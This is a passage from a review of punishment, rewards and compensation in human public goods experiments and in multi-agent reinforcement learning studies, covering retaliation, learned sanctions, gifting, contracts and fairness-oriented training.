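| Session 2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Session 3 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

The working paper gives an overall rise of only 5%, from 3.59 to 3.77, but the averages for the three sessions imply a rise of about 40%, to 5.0. In a separate control session where nobody could retaliate, punishment raised contributions by about 50%, from 6.9 to 10.4. Retaliation therefore did less harm to average contributions over all ten rounds than the 5% figure suggests. But in the final rounds, players contributed 3.1 tokens when targets could retaliate, compared with 9.3 in the control session. Each session had only 12 people, so a few persistent free riders could lower its average, and Nikiforakis reports that four players in session 2 never contributed anything.

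The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reaches a firmer conclusion. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders when the free riders could punish them in return, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups without punishment, even though free-riding was the norm in the groups without it. Again, targets retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. They seemed to do so partly for strategic reasons and partly from a desire to get even.

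Fear of retaliation deters observers who were not themselves treated unfairly from punishing, too. In the three-person game of *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014), observers punished selfish behaviour much less when the target could take revenge, yet selfish behaviour was no more common than when observers were safe. Perhaps the observers' sanctions were too light to deter anyone even when revenge was impossible, as Carpenter and Matthews noted of earlier experiments. Or offenders may not have foreseen that observers would punish less, and they could not learn this in a game played only once.

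Engelmann and Nikiforakis, who extended the public goods game to 30 rounds, cite evolutionary models that give little reason to hope that groups would learn to avoid feuds if they had more time. In these models, punishment among peers is less likely to raise a group's earnings when players have many ways to punish, even in the long run.

A sanction that pays the victims could provoke revenge just as easily, since the offender loses money either way, but the victims would be better able to bear the cost.

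### Rewards alongside sanctions

Groups can also encourage cooperation by paying those who contribute. *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007) compared groups of four that could reward, sanction, do both or do neither, with nine groups in each condition. In every round, players divided six tokens between themselves and the group. A token they kept earned them 10 cents, and a token they contributed earned 5 cents for every member. After ten rounds, players in the three conditions with rewards or sanctions received six more tokens per round, which they could keep for 10 cents each or spend on the others. A token spent on a sanction took 10 cents from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave its recipient 10 cents.

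| What players could do | Contributions | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rose at first, then fell below the level without rewards | Rewards only moved money between players |
| Sanction | Stayed above the level without sanctions | Lower at first, higher only in later rounds |
| Reward and sanction | Highest of all | Highest of all |

A reward resembles compensation, but the money comes from inside the group, often from players the free rider has also harmed. If three contributors reward one another equally, each only gets back what they gave. The free rider keeps their gain and misses only the rewards they might have earned by contributing.

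Withholding all six tokens gains a player 30 cents. To make full contribution more profitable, the others must therefore spend more than three tokens on rewarding a contributor in every round. Each of them would earn more by keeping the tokens and letting others do the rewarding, so rewards suffer from second-order free-riding. Sanctions have the same weakness at first, but as Sefton and colleagues observe, a threat that works no longer has to be carried out, whereas an expected reward always has to be paid. This fits the experiment, in which players initially used rewards more often than sanctions, but the use of rewards declined faster and was lower by the later rounds.

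This decline is also relevant to the preference for compensation described in the previous section, because most of those observers faced the choice only once or a few times. Players in Sefton's groups also preferred the kinder response, rewarding, at first, but the preference faded when the same people had to keep paying. The comparison is loose because Sefton's players rewarded contributors mainly for contributing, not for suffering a loss.

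The exchange rate also affects how much rewards can raise earnings. Sefton's rewards gave the recipient the same amount they cost the giver. If each token had been worth three to its recipient, as each dollar of compensation was in van Doorn's scenarios, players could have raised one another's earnings without contributing more to the project. Higher earnings in such a game would not by themselves show that rewards had made people more cooperative.

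*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 measured effects from social dilemma experiments with adults. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70, but the difference was not statistically significant. Punishment worked better when people stayed in the same group than when they changed groups or played only once, which agrees with Fehr and Gächter's results. The analysis detected no difference in effect between incentives from other players and incentives from a central authority.

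These effects are on cooperation only. Balliet and colleagues note that an incentive can increase cooperation and still be very inefficient, once you count what the group spends on monitoring and on the incentive itself. They also left out conditions in which players could both reward and punish, so their averages neither support nor contradict Sefton's finding that the combination works best.

Balliet and colleagues found that rewards and punishments changed behaviour more when they cost something to give than when they were free. They had predicted this, reasoning that people who see others pay for an incentive will believe that those others want cooperation and are not just serving themselves. Participants in the Justice Game paid nothing for any response, so by this reasoning a real offender there might learn less from being punished for free than from losing the same amount to someone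 who had paid to take it. However, the studies with free incentives often differed in other ways, such as having players vote on whom to punish or having the experimenter supply the sanctions, so the cost may not be what made the difference.

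## Reinforcement learners that can punish

The students in the public goods experiments punished free riders from the first round. A reinforcement learner that values only its own reward has to discover by trial and error that punishing is worth the reward it gives up, and it usually fails to. Depending on the game, the artificial agents in this section could fine another agent, refuse its offer or undercut its price, but none could compensate a victim.

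A single round is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose A keeps taking $9 of the $10, and B can either accept its $1 or spend it to cut A down to $1. A learns by the rule from the opening section, with a learning rate of 0.1, and currently values the 9/1 split at 9 and an even split at 5. B looks further ahead. It uses *Q-learning*, a common method that adds the expected future to each reward. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give an update equivalent to this one:

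new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The *discount factor* γ sets how much weight B gives future rewards. At γ = 0.9, receiving $1 in every round forever is worth 10, so B values accepting at 10. Suppose B's estimate for punishing also starts at 10.

B now punishes once. Its reward is 0, and it still faces a greedy A in the next round, a position it values at 10. The bracket is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10, or −1, and B's estimate for punishing falls to 9.9. From then on B prefers to accept. A received $1 where it expected $9, so its estimate for the greedy split falls from 9 to 8.2. That estimate would fall below 5 only after seven punishments in a row, but B stops after one.

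B never learns that seven punishments would have cost it $7 and then earned it an extra $4 in every later round. Occasional random punishments don't help much, because each greedy split that B accepts in between moves A's estimate back towards 9. In a larger group, A's other victims would benefit from B's punishments without sharing the cost, which is second-order free-riding again.

Experiments with more capable learners have mostly had similar results. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave groups of five selfish learners a beam that took 1 point from its user and 50 from its target, but the groups still did badly in both games. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, added a punishing action to several established learning methods, but most of them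 failed to learn to punish usefully. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, found that no population learned to punish when fining a defector left the punisher 3 points worse off.

### Envy as an immediate reward

Hughes and colleagues got some of their learners to punish by adding Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion to the reward. Players in the games collect apples at different moments, so each agent compares running totals in which older apples count for less.

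With envy, a penalty for being behind, B no longer has to wait to benefit from punishing. The strongest results came with a weight of 5 on being behind. With four other players, each apple of another player's lead then reduces the agent's reward by 1.25. An agent that fires the beam loses 1 apple and falls an apple further behind each of the three players it did not fine, so its reward drops by 4.75 in total. The fine also wipes out the target's lead, which restores 1.25 for every apple of that lead. If the other players are at least level with the agent, it therefore recovers this loss immediately when the target is about four apples ahead, whether or not the target learns from the fine.

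In the Harvest game, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the others for overharvesting. But the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained, much as sanctions did in the early rounds of the human experiments.

Envy did not help in the Cleanup game, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. Fining a player who stays in the orchard gives that player a reason to avoid the beam, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Aversion to being ahead worked better. In groups of five agents that all had it, two regularly cleaned and nobody needed to punish. But selfish agents can easily exploit such players, so the method works only when most of the group shares the aversion.

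Hughes and colleagues also delayed the inequity signal, and its benefit disappeared in both games. This supports their explanation that the signal works because it arrives at the moment of the offence, long before the apples run out. We can learn little about justice from this result, however, because an envious agent has a reason to fine anyone ahead of it, including a player who got there by luck.

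### Paying agents to punish

Several later projects rewarded punishment directly. In *Learning to penalize other learning agents* (2021), Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien studied Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that punishment by third parties supported cooperation in that game in populations of up to 128 agents. When Tang and colleagues tested the method in four more complicated games, the extra reward for punishing distracted the agents from the games, and in three of the four they did worse than plain independent learners.

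Someone also has to decide which acts deserve punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues (2021) tried to let the agents decide this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*. Tang and colleagues tested another norm-learning method, attributed to Yaman and colleagues, that also gives agents an extra reward for punishing. In a coin-collecting game, both players came to punish every action the other took, and neither learned to collect coins.

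In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the designer sets the rules and includes "silly" ones that benefit nobody. Twelve agents gathered berries and could punish one another for breaking rules. According to Dasgupta and Musolesi, agents punished the innocent less often when there were silly rules, because the extra rules made it easier to learn whom to punish. They object that berries were plentiful, so no agent had to choose between its own interest and the group's, and that the experiment used only one population size.

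In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, five agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for ten rounds, then change partners, and this repeats 2,000 times. After each round, some agents may punish. The punisher loses 10 points and the target loses 3. If the target had just defected, the environment gives the punisher 12 points, for a net gain of 2. An agent that punishes a cooperator receives nothing from the environment and loses the full 10.

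Every population learned to cooperate with this payment, but none did when the researchers cut it to 7 points, which produces the net cost of 3 mentioned earlier. Agents in these populations could still improve their reputation by fining defectors, and some could choose partners by reputation, but neither made up for the smaller payment.

| Who may punish | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Fines on cooperators |
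|---|---|---|---|
| The partner (direct punishment) | Lowest of the three | Highest | Common at first, then nearly absent |
| Uninvolved agents (third-party punishment) | Higher | In between | Continued to the end |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued, with twice as many chances to punish |

Under direct punishment, agents often fined cooperators at first, and defection remained common for about 350 ten-round episodes. This frequent defection helped them learn to fine, because an agent that does not yet distinguish defectors from cooperators gains from fining only if at least five in six of its targets have defected. From about episode 140, the agents quickly learned to fine defectors and leave cooperators alone.

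Third-party punishers led to cooperation sooner. Defectors then became scarce before every agent had learned whom to fine, and some agents kept fining cooperators. Arbitrary rules like Köster's might help by giving agents minor offences to practise on once serious ones are rare, though Dasgupta and Musolesi did not try this.

The difference in total reward depends heavily on the point values assigned to punishment. When a punisher fines a defector, the punisher gains 2 points and the target loses 3, so the pair loses 1 point overall. When a punisher fines a cooperator, the pair loses 13. A few mistakes can therefore cancel the benefit of slightly more cooperation, and the third-party populations might have earned the higher total reward if each mistake had lost fewer points. The 12 points also come from outside the population, like the money for compensation in the Justice Game.

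Some of the difference in cooperation between third-party and direct punishment may come from what the agents knew rather than from who punished them. Agents could see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate under third-party punishment, but not under direct punishment. The researchers had given each arrangement the information that worked best for it in earlier trials.

An agent's reputation rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it fined a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it fined a cooperator. Where agents could choose partners by reputation, they learned to pick cooperators almost every time. Choosing partners this way raised cooperation under direct punishment and evened out the cycles in which defection and punishment rose and fell together. Under third-party punishment, it slightly slowed learning. Letting third-party punishers see reputations caused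 defection to take over. They seem to have done better when they judged an agent's current act without knowing its history.

Unjust punishment among these agents differs from the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found. Some of the students in their experiments were probably taking revenge. The artificial punisher receives information only about what the two players did in the latest round, so it cannot retaliate for an earlier fine. It fines cooperators because it has not yet learned that it loses 10 points by doing so.

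### Punishing by formula

Tang and colleagues addressed agents' reluctance to punish by removing the choice. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, an agent learns how to move, collect and hunt, but a fixed formula determines whom it fines and how heavily. The agent therefore cannot learn to save reward by leaving punishment to others.

Each agent first trains a *defection predictor*, a neural network that takes what the agent can see and what the other players did, and assigns a probability to each action that one target player might take. Training raises the probabilities of the actions that would leave the agent with the least reward. A second term in the training objective spreads the probabilities out, so that the network does not settle on one action too early. The method treats an action as a defection if its probability is higher than a uniform guess would give it,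 which is 20% when the target has five possible actions. The researchers then freeze the network and train the agent's behaviour.

This training does not refer to a fair share. An action counts as a defection because it hurts the agent judging it, so in principle a player who took back stolen goods could also count as a defector.

The next part of the formula sets the probability of punishing. The method divides time into windows of equal length and counts how often the target defects in each. A window counts as a failure of punishment if defections did not fall from the previous window, or if they stayed close to their past average, unless they were already very rare. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past windows that were failures. It starts at 1, and the first windows count as successes by default. Against a player who never stops defecting, ten windows would contain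 nine failures, and the probability would fall to 0.1.

The formula takes more from worse offenders, as reversal does in the $10 game. The action the predictor rates most harmful draws the full fine, δ, and costs the punisher *c*. A defection rated half as likely draws half the fine at half the cost. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, agents that gave nothing received the full fine, those that gave 0.1 received 79% of it, those that gave 0.2 received 70%, and full contributors were not fined.

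Tang and colleagues derive how large the fine must be in a public goods game where *n* players each keep or contribute an endowment *e* and the game multiplies contributions by *r*. A player who contributes gives up *e* and gets back *er*/*n* of its own money. A player who contributes nothing pays δ to each of the *n* − 1 others' sanctions. The player's income from other people's contributions is the same either way, and so is what it expects to spend on punishing, so both cancel. Contributing is better when

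*er*/*n* − *e* + (*n* − 1)δ > 0

With five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, each contributor loses 0.4 before sanctions. Four fines must together exceed that loss, so each fine, δ, must be above 0.1. The learning rule raises the probability of contributing whenever this condition holds, and on this basis Tang and colleagues claim that their agents converge to full cooperation.

In simulations by Tang and colleagues, a fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only at costs of 0.4 or less. The theory, however, predicts cooperation at a fine of 0.2 whatever the cost, because the cost cancels out. Tang and colleagues still describe the match with the theory as close, and they suggest that a high punishment cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the fine is a weak deterrent.

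The derivation also assumes that every other player always punishes. If each punishes with probability *p*, the last term becomes (*n* − 1)*p*δ, and a fine of 0.2 deters free-riding only if *p* is above one half. The fine of 0.7 used in the main experiments deters it as long as *p* is above about 0.14. A free rider that kept free-riding for ten windows would have lowered *p* to 0.1, making free-riding profitable again, but the agents in the simulations stopped long before that.

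The researchers then tested the method in four games on a grid. The table gives the fine in each game, which they chose to offset the gain from defecting. The punisher loses the same amount. The last three columns show the group's reward from the game.

| Game and players | Selfish act | Fine | Full method | Untrained predictor | Probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, 2 | Taking a coin of the partner's colour: +1 for the taker, −2 for the partner | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
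| Snowdrift, 4 | Letting others clear snow, which costs the clearer 4 and gives everyone 6 | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt, 4 | Catching a hare alone for 1 when two could catch a stag worth 10 | 0.4 | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging, 12 | Taking forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently cuts other berries from 3 to 1 | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The intended behavior is easy to learn because the fines exceed the gains from misbehaving. In the Coin Game, stealing a coin earns 1 and brings a fine of 1.1. In the stag hunt, a hare is worth 1, and fines from the three other players total 1.2.

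The full method did best in all four games. A method in which agents share rewards came closest in the first three, but did worse than plain independent learners in Foraging. Another method gave each agent a second network that learned whom to punish to raise the group's total reward. It solved none of the four games. This comparison is the most informative about learned punishment, since these agents had the same power to fine but had to learn how to use it.

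When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialised network, the Coin Game reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01. The agents still punished, but for arbitrary reasons, so the drop shows how harmful badly aimed fines are rather than how the group would do without fines.

Fixing the probability of punishing at 1 made almost no difference, because all the agents soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. Letting the probability fall mattered only against opponents programmed to defect forever, where it kept the punisher from losing reward on fines that could not change their behavior. The rewards in the table exclude the fines and what punishers lost by imposing them, so they overstate what the agents earned while learning.

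### Refusing an offer

Agents can learn to punish without a special motive, payment or formula if the punisher keeps meeting the offender and receives all the benefit of the punishment. Both conditions hold in the repeated ultimatum game, because a proposer who raises their offer after a rejection raises it for the same responder who rejected them.

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learners repeatedly divide a sum of 1. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chose its minimum acceptable offer from the same three amounts. Each was rewarded only for its own earnings, and both could see the previous round's offer and minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the pair learned to split the sum equally in more than 80% of cases. Learners that forgot quickly or gave little weight to future rewards settled on offers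 of 0.3.

Pairs first dropped the combinations that led to no deal. After that, a responder receiving 0.3 sometimes tried holding out for 0.5. In some runs the proposer raised its offer and the even split became stable. In others the proposer did not, and the responder went back to accepting 0.3.

Rejecting a low offer benefits a responder only if it values future rounds. If roles are fixed, a responder with a discount factor of 0.9 gains by rejecting 0.3 as long as the proposer switches to an even split after at most four rejections. If the low offer is 0.1, the limit is fifteen rejections. If it is 0.45, a single rejection at best breaks even. The simulations followed this pattern, with even splits nearly universal when the low offer was very small and about as common as low offers when it was 0.45. Responders rejected low offers under 0.2 about 80% of the time, which resembles human behaviour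 in ultimatum experiments, although the simulated responders had a hundred million rounds of practice.

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), Zhang, Ou and colleagues, the same group, later gave both players a second goal by adding a fairness reward whenever the two payoffs were equal. A weight ω set how much this reward counted relative to money. As ω rose, proposers offered half more reliably, while responders' demands fell and then rose again. With a fairness reward of 0.2, most responders insisted on 0.5 when ω was 0.2, accepted 0.3 when ω was 0.5, and insisted on 0.5 again when ω was 0.8.

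At a low weight, the proposer mainly seeks money, so the responder has to threaten rejection to get an even split. At a medium weight, the proposer offers half even without that threat. Low offers then occur only as occasional random trials, and the responder earns more by accepting the 0.3 than by rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues call this forgiveness.

The second change follows from how the model defines fairness. Rejection leaves both players with nothing, which counts as an equal outcome, so both receive the fairness reward. A responder facing an offer of 0.3 therefore compares (1 − ω) × 0.3 for accepting with ω × 0.2 for rejecting. Ignoring later rounds, rejecting is better when ω exceeds 0.6, which lies between the medium and high weights in the simulations. At a low weight, the responder rejects to change the proposer's later behaviour, while at a high weight it rejects because it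 prefers both players getting nothing to an unequal split.

When fairness has no weight, even splits also depend on what the proposer can see. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues gave the fairness goal only to the responder and let the proposer see only its own last offer. Both players settled on 0.3 when the responder put little or no weight on fairness, and even splits returned as that weight rose.

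### Punishing a price cut

Two firms that compete repeatedly are in a similar position, since a firm that punishes its rival can gain from the rival's better behaviour. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studied pairs of artificial sellers that kept prices high. The "offender" here is the seller that cuts its price, which benefits customers. The study therefore concerns collusion rather than fairness, but it carefully tests whether agents have learned to punish.

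Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to lower its price for one period, and compared the other seller's price with its price in the original. A seller that maximises its current profit also lowers its price somewhat, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the rival's cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. Q-learners that stored a separate value for every price lowered theirs by 1.3 units, enough to make the forced cut unprofitable. In a simulated trading market, similar learners did not punish.

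The researchers also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, and the outcome depended on the rival they trained against:

- Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup and ignored their rival.
- Models trained against a seller that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but did not punish a rival that cut its own.
- Models trained against a seller that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. In four of nine training runs, copies of the resulting model made a 10% cut unprofitable for each other.

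None of the language models learned to start a price war, meaning a cut deep enough to stop the rival's undercutting, although a war would have earned more than matching. In each run, the model faced undercutting about 40,000 times and tried a war only 5 to 23 times. The Q-learners tried every price and learned to start a war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. With the same amount of experience as the language models, they learned to start one in only one of 50 runs.

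This is B's difficulty from the start of the section again, because the learner punishes too rarely to see what punishing achieves. Tran and Yu tested that explanation by replacing one answer in ten with a war and letting the model learn from the result. In all four runs, the model then learned to wage wars without being forced, in 30% to 58% of its answers to undercutting. In three of the four, though, it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced a war during training.

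## Reinforcement learners that can pay or redistribute

An agent that pays another gives up reward now in the hope of better treatment later, so paying should be about as hard to learn by trial and error as punishing. Researchers have still given reinforcement learners several ways to transfer reward to one another. A payment is compensation if it goes to an agent that has just lost something, a bribe if it is meant to keep an agent from doing harm, and a wage if it is given in return for useful work. Agents can also agree to share their income before any of them has done anything wrong.

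### Gifts

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) let agents give reward directly to one another. Ten agents played the Harvest game, earning 1 point per apple. Each had a tagging beam, which removed another agent from the game for 25 time steps. Each also had a gifting beam, which divided 1 point equally among all the other agents in range. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost that point. Under two other rules, gifts came from a separate budget that the agent could not spend on itself. One rule set this budget at 40 points per episode, and the other added 1 point to it for every two apples the agent collected.

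Agents without gifts overharvested from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500 of training, as did agents with either kind of budget. Agents with zero-sum gifts had only a slight dip in returns and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

These gifts did not compensate particular agents. The agents could not tell one another apart, and a gift went to everyone in range, so an agent that had just stripped a patch bare received as much as its neighbours. Lupu and Precup trace much of the benefit to tagging. Learners act at random early in training, so they sometimes fired the gifting beam by accident and lost a point if anybody was in range. Tagging the agents in front of them prevented that loss, so they learned early to aim the tagging beam. They later used it to keep the number of harvesters low enough for the apples to survive. Gifts may also have taught some restraint, because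 agents trained with the zero-sum rule were slower to turn greedy when the researchers switched off both beams. But agents almost stopped gifting under every rule, and all the groups ended up with the same level of equality.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, show why zero-sum gifts fade. If agent *i* gives *g* and there are *N* agents, gifts change its reward by

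−*g* + (the sum of the others' gifts) ÷ (*N* − 1)

The agent would earn *g* more by giving nothing, whatever the others do. In a game played once, therefore, no agent gives anything at any equilibrium, which is an outcome where no agent can do better by changing only its own action.

Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt, a game in which two agents earn 2 points each if both hunt. An agent that forages earns 1 whatever the other does, and one that hunts alone loses points. If that loss is 6, hunting earns more on average than foraging only when the partner hunts more than 87.5% of the time. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with both agents hunting, with and without the option to give 10 points.

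| Loss for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| 6, over ten rounds with the same partner | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that gifts make hunting less risky, but in a single round a gift arrives whatever the receiver does, so it adds the same amount to the payoffs from hunting and foraging. In their mathematical model, where agents follow their true average payoffs, the gift received cancels out of the learning rule, and only the giver's loss can affect learning. That loss drives agents away from giving and towards whichever of the other two actions they already take more often, which helps agents that start out hunting most of the time. So gifts probably did not work by making hunting less risky, at least in that model. Even with gifts, most runs of the stag hunt ended in foraging.

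The zero-sum and fixed-budget rules are still in use, for example in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026).

### Learning what to pay for

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts from a delay that also keeps agents from learning to punish. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes, but an ordinary learner looks for benefits within the current episode.

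Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a second neural network. This network takes what the agent sees and what the others did, and sets a payment to each of them, between zero and a fixed cap. An agent's total reward is then

reward from the game + payments from the other agents

The agents play an episode and update their behaviour using these totals. They then play a second episode, and each payer adjusts its payment network to increase its own game reward from that episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first. This adjustment can account for how a payment changes the recipient's behaviour through learning.

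The charge affects only the payment network. LIO does not subtract it from the reward that trains the payer's other behaviour, so these payments are not quite transfers. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) contrasts them with its own gifts, which agents take out of their earnings.

In the two-player Escape Room game, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10, making the best possible total 9. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total, and ordinary learners with an added "give reward" action solved the game only in some of 20 runs. LIO agents consistently came close to 9. In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total approached that of a single controller trained to maximise the joint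 reward. The cleaner had given up apples, but the other agent was rewarding it for making apples grow, not compensating it for a wrong.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a LIO agent used payments that raised its victim's reward but kept the exploitation going. In this version, both players lose 1 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and its victim loses 3. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate, but when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to go on cooperating. Against a defector, the partner loses only 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, so any payment above 1 is enough. With a payment of 1.1, the partner would end with −1.9, slightly better than the −2 of mutual defection but well below the −1 of mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that agents could misuse incentives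 in this way, and that recipients in their system cannot refuse them.

### Sharing income before play

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that agents promise one another a fixed share of all their future rewards instead of setting a payment for each action. Each agent then has a stake in the others' success. The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

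In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on incentive theory, a lone defector earned 3 and its victim −1. If each player promises the other a quarter of its income, the defector ends with ¾ × 3 + ¼ × (−1) = 2, the same as it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The self-interest level, on this calculation, is 75%. The victim ends with 0 instead of −1, still 2 less than under mutual cooperation, so the arrangement does more to deter defection than to compensate the victim.

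The public goods game played by students in groups of four requires much more sharing. A contributed token costs the contributor 0.6 and brings each of the others 0.4. A player who keeps a share *s* of their own income and receives an equal part of what each of the others gives away gains by contributing when 0.4 × (1 − *s*) exceeds 0.6 × *s*, which means *s* must be below 40%. In the $10 game, player A's unfair gain equals B's loss, so an agreement to share less than half never deters A, and an agreement to share half is the same as equity restoration.

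Willis and colleagues also report that games that look alike can require very different amounts of sharing. In some, larger groups need no more sharing than small ones, while in others the agents have to share nearly everything. The agents need to agree only once, before play, but something must enforce the agreement, and Willis and colleagues leave that to reputation, legal contracts or other means.

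### A contract that makes the offender pay

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents tie payments to what they do. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, each agent's reward becomes

reward from the game + transfer set by the contract

The transfers always sum to zero, so no outside money enters. The agents can act freely, but the environment applies the transfers automatically and no agent can refuse to pay.

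Their main example uses the same prisoner's dilemma as LIO, with a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. The contract amounts to restitution agreed in advance. The table also includes calculated results for other payment amounts.

| Payment after one player defects | Defector ends with | Victim ends with | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | Defecting pays |
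| 1 | −1 | −2 | The defector breaks even |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | Defecting no longer pays, and the two end equal |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | The victim is as well off as under mutual cooperation |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | The victim gains from the offence |

With a payment of 1.5, cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a player loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, a player loses 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. The payment would leave a victim 0.5 short of full compensation, but the players never have to make it if the contract works.

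Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts and observe everything, every equilibrium that rules out empty threats gives the group the highest possible total. But the division can be very unequal. Without a contract, each player in the example expects −2. The proposer can add a signing fee of 1, which leaves its partner with −2 under the contract and the proposer with 0. The contract prevents defection only because the partner accepts this unequal deal, which puts the partner in the position of a responder in the ultimatum game. When that game was repeated, Q-learners in the responder's position sometimes obtained an even split by holding out. Learners that negotiate many contracts might do the same, but the theorem covers only a single proposal.

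Christoffersen and colleagues report that, in experiments with two, four and eight agents, agents using contracts and the team's own training procedure earned about as much total reward as a joint controller, or more, in complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest. Total reward does not show how the agents divided the gains.

### Training agents towards equal shares

Some designers write fairness into what each agent learns to want, so that nobody has to respond to an unfair split at all. In an early example, Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced an agent's own reward with

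(*m* ÷ *c*) ÷ (ε + |*u* ÷ *m* − 1|)

Here *u* is the agent's average reward so far, *m* is the group's average, and *c* is the most an agent can earn in one step. The constant ε, set at 0.1, prevents division by zero. The numerator grows as the group uses its resources better, and the denominator grows as the agent's average moves above or below the group's. In the $10 game, the group's average is $5 for any split, so A's reward would be nine times as high after an even split as after a 9/1 split.

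A single network had trouble pursuing both goals, so Jiang and Lu split the task. One part of each agent tried to earn as much as possible, other parts learned different ways to behave, and a controller switched among them. When four agents shared one resource, self-interested learners used it 96% of the time, but the best-off agent had it for 88% of the time and the worst-off never did. Agents using Jiang and Lu's method used it 90% of the time, and each agent's share was between about 18% and 28%. In a second game, agents grew larger and faster whenever they ate, which gave early leaders a lasting advantage. Self-interested agents ate 791 items in total, with individual totals ranging from 1 to 202. Jiang and Lu's agents ate 830, with individual totals ranging from 79 to 94.

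A more recent method changes the direction of learning instead of the reward. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025), each agent calculates how to change its network to raise its own return, and how to change it to raise the group's average return. These two directions are called *gradients*. If they do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted mixture. If they do, it follows the gradient of whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. For an agent earning less than the group's average, with its own gradient *I* and the group's gradient *C*, the update is

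*I* − (*I* · *C* ÷ |*C*|²) × *C*

If *I* is (3, −1) and *C* is (0, 2), the update is (3, 0). The agent keeps the part of *I* that helps itself and drops the part that would hurt the group. An agent ahead of the average does the reverse.

Kim and Sycara judge the results by *α-fairness*, a family of measures in which a higher α (unrelated to the earlier ones) gives more weight to the worst-off. Each measure sums *r*^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α) over the returns *r*, or the logarithm of *r* when α is 1. They report the average return (α = 0), the geometric mean (α = 1) and the lowest return (α approaching infinity). A $9/$1 split and an even split of $10 both average $5, but their geometric means are $3 and $5 and their lowest shares are $1 and $5.

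They also report the *Gini coefficient*, where 0 means equal returns and higher values mean more inequality. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| What the agents learned from | Unfair coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
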